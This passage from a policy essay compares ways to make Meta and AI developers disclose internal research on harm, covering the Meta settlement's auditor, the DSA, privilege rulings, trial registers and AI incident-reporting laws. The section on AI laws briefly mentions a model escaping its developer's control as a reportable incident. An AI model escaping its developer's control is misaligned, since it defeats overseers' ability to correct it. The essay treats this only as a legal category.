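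Because the company writes the assessment, it can turn the "one in three" slide into a paragraph about how some users may compare themselves with others. The regulator then has to know enough to ask for the slide. The process is also slow. Platforms owed their first assessments in August 2023, but the public couldn't read them until November 2024, about 15 months later.

Outside researchers offer a partial check. Under EU rules that took effect in October 2025, scientists approved by a national regulator can request unpublished data to study systemic risk. The rules list the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users, as an example of such data. A researcher could ask for the results of something like Project Daisy, Instagram's test of hiding like counts, but would first have to guess that the test existed. Also in October 2025, the European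 Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had made it too hard for researchers to get even public data, which Meta disputed.

European law may protect a company's communications with its lawyers less than American law does. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's highest court held that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in the Commission's competition investigations. If courts apply the same rule to the Digital Services Act, European regulators could read exchanges that Meta kept from American states for years.

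### What the auditor of Meta can see

The settlement gives US overseers, for the first time, an auditor who can look inside Meta without their having to sue first. A committee of up to six attorneys general from both parties chooses the auditor jointly with Meta (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The auditor can question staff and examine systems, raw data, internal documents and communications, but only as far as needed to check that Meta has made the agreed changes. The auditor can't access privileged material.

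The auditor reports to the committee and can take concerns to it directly. If the auditor finds a "material weakness", Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. The public gets only summaries. Jeff Allen, chief research officer of the non-profit Integrity Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the full reports confidential. Parents therefore won't be able to judge for themselves how often the apps put children in contact with dangerous adults.

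Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack write in *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough* that the auditor is the most important part of the deal, because nobody outside Meta had previously chosen a person to examine its product design. Meta has a say in the choice, but this still improves on the DSA, under which the platform picks its own auditor. According to Swift's *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (2026), New Mexico won its case but couldn't get an auditor in its court order.

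None of this requires Meta to report new research. The day after the settlement, Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, said that it contained "no real disclosure of harm" and no monitoring of internal data that he could see, in a discussion transcribed in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026). He had spent an hour with the agreement and seems to have been wrong about the data, which the auditor can examine, but he was right about disclosure. The main terms the parties list in the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026) are time limits, age checks, tools for parents and payments.

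Whether the auditor sees a new finding will therefore depend on its subject. If Meta's researchers discover in 2027 that hiding like counts does nothing for teenagers' moods, the auditor could reasonably ask for the study, because hidden counts are a required change. If they discover that infinite scroll makes teenagers lose an hour of sleep, the auditor might come across the study in an email but would have no obvious right to request it. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll.

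The states have described the auditor's task more broadly. The Wisconsin Department of Justice announced that the auditor and the committee would regularly assess the "efficacy" of the new features as well as whether Meta had introduced them. To judge efficacy properly, an auditor would have to ask whether teenagers are better off, and would naturally start with Meta's own surveys. Béjar went further, telling Bansal and Hendrix that someone independent must measure the harm young people experience and that Meta should have to achieve results.

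The audit will take time to produce results. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), Meta has six months from late August 2026 to make the product changes, so nobody can say much about their effects before the spring of 2027. Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack write that the oversight lasts five years, while Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, writes that Meta's obligations last ten. Both could be right if the oversight ends before Meta's other obligations do.

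California's attorney general promised that the auditor would have "expansive access to information and resources", according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). That access excludes privileged material, so the auditor can't read a lawyer's advice to cancel a study, or a draft that lawyers edited, if the edits count as legal advice. Meta also makes the first decision about what is privileged, as it did with part of the 2023 chat about Mosseri's slides.

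The limit has a practical reason. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company that voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government can't withhold them from anyone else. If Meta had opened its legal files to the states' auditor, thousands of families and school districts might have been able to demand them too.

The auditor can partly get around the limit by asking about facts. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege protects what people tell their lawyers, but not the facts themselves. Meta could withhold a lawyer's comment on a slide about eating-disorder content, but the auditor could still request the slide's figures, which come from Meta's data, if it thought to ask for them.

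The ban on misleading statements gives Meta a reason to check its research before it advertises a safety feature. If Meta makes a false claim about one, the states can ask Judge Gonzalez Rogers to enforce her order instead of starting a new case that might last three years. But like the deception claims Meta settled, the ban punishes false speech, so Meta can comply by saying less.

### Protecting companies that share research

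A reporting duty can discourage companies from doing research, so some areas of US law protect companies that investigate themselves. The closest parallel is in lending law. A bank may send pairs of testers, alike except for their race, to ask for the same loan and see whether staff treat them differently. If the test reveals possible discrimination, the law generally stops regulators and rejected applicants from using the results against the bank, but only if the bank takes suitable corrective action.

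Federal law lets a bank show privileged documents to its regulators without giving up the privilege against anyone else. A similar law for social media and AI companies would remove the problem in *Pacific Pictures*. Meta could then let an auditor read its lawyers' edits to a slide without losing the right to withhold them from plaintiffs.

A protection for research on harm would need limits, or companies would use it to keep damaging documents out of court. If sending a study to a regulator made it inadmissible everywhere, Meta's lawyers would have sent the body-image slides to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 and then objected when the states tried to show them to a jury. The states' deception claims would then probably have failed for lack of evidence.

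A better version of this protection would cover the report but not the underlying data, so plaintiffs could still hire an expert to analyse the same numbers. It would lapse if the company didn't act on the finding within a set time, and it wouldn't apply if the company had told the public the opposite of what its study found. Under those terms, Facebook could have shared the 2019 slides safely, but it would have lost the protection by giving Congress a misleading account of them.

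None of these rules deals well with a study that a company abandons, but the rules for clinical trials do. US law requires the sponsors of most clinical trials of drugs and medical devices to register each trial on a public website within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and to post results within a year of finishing the main measurements. Others can then see that a trial existed even if the sponsor stops it. A similar register for experiments on users' health, open to regulators if not to the public, would have recorded Project Mercury before its results were known.

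Sponsors often ignore that law as well. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that only about 41% of the trials they checked had posted results on time. The law also exempts small feasibility studies of devices. Under a rule that copied this exemption, Facebook could have described Mercury's pilot as a feasibility study and avoided registering it.

### What AI laws cover

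AI developers have more reporting duties than social media companies, but in the United States those duties mainly cover disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns "catastrophic risk", the risk that a very powerful model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, closely follows California's law. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, starting in 2028.

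The EU's AI Act is broader. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's health. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but must still comply with the act.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
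|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as a model causing injury after its developer loses control of it | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in an emergency |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar incidents | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
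| EU AI Act and code | A serious incident involving a powerful general-purpose model | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | EU AI Office |

These deadlines apply to events instead of documents, so a developer could keep its lawyers' emails private and still have to report what happened.

California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The state therefore gets unpublished findings on a schedule, before anything has gone wrong and without having to ask. The summaries also cover unreleased models, which system cards often omit. The same duty applied to research on users' mental health would have been very useful in Meta's case, because no finding would have waited much longer than three months. But the duty is limited to catastrophic risk, as is the law's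 ban on false statements about safety.

SB 53's whistleblower protection has similar limits. It covers employees who work on critical safety risks and report a serious danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An AI company employee who wanted to disclose a study of depressed users, as Haugen disclosed Meta's research, would have to rely on other laws.

A separate California law, SB 243, requires companies that run "companion" chatbots to tell the state each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to a crisis service. These counts could reveal a sudden rise in distress, but companies don't have to disclose what they have learned about its cause. Lawyers may also argue about which general-purpose chatbots count as companions.

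Europe's code of practice is more promising. It requires developers to analyse four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. It also asks them to look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health. A developer that found its chatbot was worsening depression across a large population would struggle to explain why it hadn't told the AI Office. It might argue that depression doesn't come from the model's most advanced capabilities, which are the main focus of the act's definition of systemic risk.

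Federal policy could weaken the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 partly prepares California for a national rule by letting the state accept an equivalent federal incident report in place of a state one.

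### Three findings, ten rules

This comparison uses three findings. It assumes that the product and platform rules were in force, and covered apps and chatbots, when each company got its result, but it takes the AI laws as written. Two of the findings are Meta's, the body-image slide of November 2019 and Project Mercury's pilot of September 2020. In the third, which is hypothetical, an AI developer finishes a randomized experiment on 1 March 2027 showing that long daily conversations with its chatbot worsen depression in some users.

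| Rule | Body-image slide | Mercury pilot | Chatbot finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product defect report | Probably no report, because the survey showed no serious injury | Doubtful | Probably a report by 16 March 2027 |
| Chemical risk report | Doubtful | Arguably a report by October 2020 | Probably a report by 31 March 2027 |
| DSA risk assessment | In some form, by November 2020 | In some form, by September 2021 | In some form, by March 2028 |
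| Auditor, as in the settlement | Only if the auditor asked | Only if the auditor asked | Only if the auditor asked |
| Protected sharing | Only if Facebook chose | Only if Facebook chose | Only if the developer chose |
| Trial-style register | No, because it was a survey | Registered at the start and results by September 2021, unless pilots were exempt | Registered at the start, results by March 2028 |
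| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | No audit until 2028 |
| California SB 243 | No | No | Only yearly counts of crisis referrals |
| EU AI Act and code | No | No | Possibly by 16 March 2027 |

The date for a product report allows ten working days to investigate and one day to file. The DSA dates are for the worst case, in which the finding arrives just after the company finishes its yearly assessment.

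The body-image slide is the hardest of the three to bring out with a reporting rule. A rule strict enough to require a report on such a small survey would also require reports on thousands of others. Probably only the DSA's yearly assessment would have revealed it, and at most ten months before Haugen did. Those ten months might have mattered, because the regulator would have had some account of the slide by November 2020, a month before Facebook answered "No" to the Senate's question about teenage girls and depression.

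The gain could be much larger for Mercury. A yearly assessment would have brought the study to a regulator by September 2021, up to 50 months before the plaintiffs' brief did. But Facebook could have left the pilot out of its assessment on the grounds that the method was flawed, and the regulator would have had no way to know. A register would have been better because it would have listed the study whatever Facebook thought of the outcome.

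The chatbot finding is the most worrying case. It would be the strongest evidence of the three because it comes from an experiment on the people affected, but no American AI law in the table would make the developer report it. A million users each becoming somewhat more depressed is not a single incident, and no model has escaped anyone's control. The duty to report is uncertain even in Europe. A randomized experiment can show that the chatbot made some users worse without showing which ones, so the developer could argue that it knows of no particular person who suffered serious harm.

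At little cost, any of these rules could also require companies to list their studies each year, with each study's title, sample size, dates and whether the company finished it. The list wouldn't reveal results, but a senator or an auditor who saw "Deactivation study, Facebook and Instagram, stopped after pilot" would know which study to ask for.

### Objections to a reporting duty

If companies had to report every sign of harm, they would send regulators far too much. Suppose a platform runs 2,000 experiments a year and checks each for an effect on well-being, using the usual statistical test. Even if none of the changes tested affects well-being, about 2.5% of the experiments, or 50, will appear to show harm by chance. A regulator with a small staff could easily miss a real problem among so many false alarms.

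If the company repeats each of the 50 experiments before reporting, only about one false alarm will remain (50 × 0.025 = 1.25). Repeating an experiment takes weeks or months, so the reporting deadline would have to allow for that. Signs of suicide or self-harm would have a shorter deadline. Even the longer deadline would be much shorter than 22 months.

In 2021 *The Intercept* reported that the EPA had received at least 1,240 reports of substantial chemical risks since January 2019 and had made only one of them publicly available. The reports had reached the agency on time, so a reporting law should say when the regulator has to publish, as well as when the company has to file.

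Trade secrets are a weaker objection, at least for research on health. The body-image slide contained nothing that a competitor could use to build a better app. Feed-ranking research can be more sensitive, because people who know exactly how many points the ranking gives each kind of reaction can exploit them. The company could file such details confidentially, and the DSA lets platforms remove them from the published version. Under American chemical law, companies generally can't keep health and safety studies secret, even when they can protect the chemical's formula.

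Constitutional limits on compelled speech are a more serious obstacle in the United States. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court reasoned that the requirement made companies give opinions on a controversial subject, even though they would have given their reports only to the state, on request. An American version of the DSA's risk assessment requirement could fail for the same reason.

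A duty to hand over existing research should be easier to defend in court than a duty to write a risk assessment. The company would not have to form any opinion, and courts have long allowed laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. Lawmakers should therefore ask for the studies themselves. Even then, Meta could argue that a regulator who demands every study of how posts affect teenagers is really regulating the posts.

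A settlement avoids the constitutional problem because the company agrees to its terms. Calvert notes that some critics think parts of Meta's deal would be unconstitutional if a statute imposed them. That makes settlements attractive to attorneys general, but a settlement can bind only a company that faces legal claims.

The remaining objection is that companies would stop looking for harm. A reporting duty makes this more likely, because every unfavourable result goes straight to the government and some will then reach plaintiffs. In the earlier example, a study is worth $2 million to a company and has a 50% chance of finding harm, which adds $100 million in liability if that finding comes out. If half of all reported findings eventually reach plaintiffs, the expected liability is 0.5 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $25 million, so the company drops the study.

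Legal protection could make the study worthwhile again if it cut the added liability, *L*, by 92%. The company goes ahead only if 0.5 × 0.5 × *L* is less than $2 million, so *L* has to fall below $8 million. A promise of confidentiality wouldn't reduce liability that much, but a rule that kept the report itself out of court might, as long as the company fixed the problem and hadn't misled anyone about it.

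Regulators could instead require the research, as drug regulators do when they refuse to approve a medicine without trials. The DSA has a milder requirement, an annual assessment, and auditors who can ask what a company has studied make it harder for the company to remain ignorant. Regulators could also specify the experiment, such as a deactivation study of older teenagers every two years, with a minimum sample size and a measure of sleep. Company lawyers could no longer block that study as too risky, because skipping it would be riskier.
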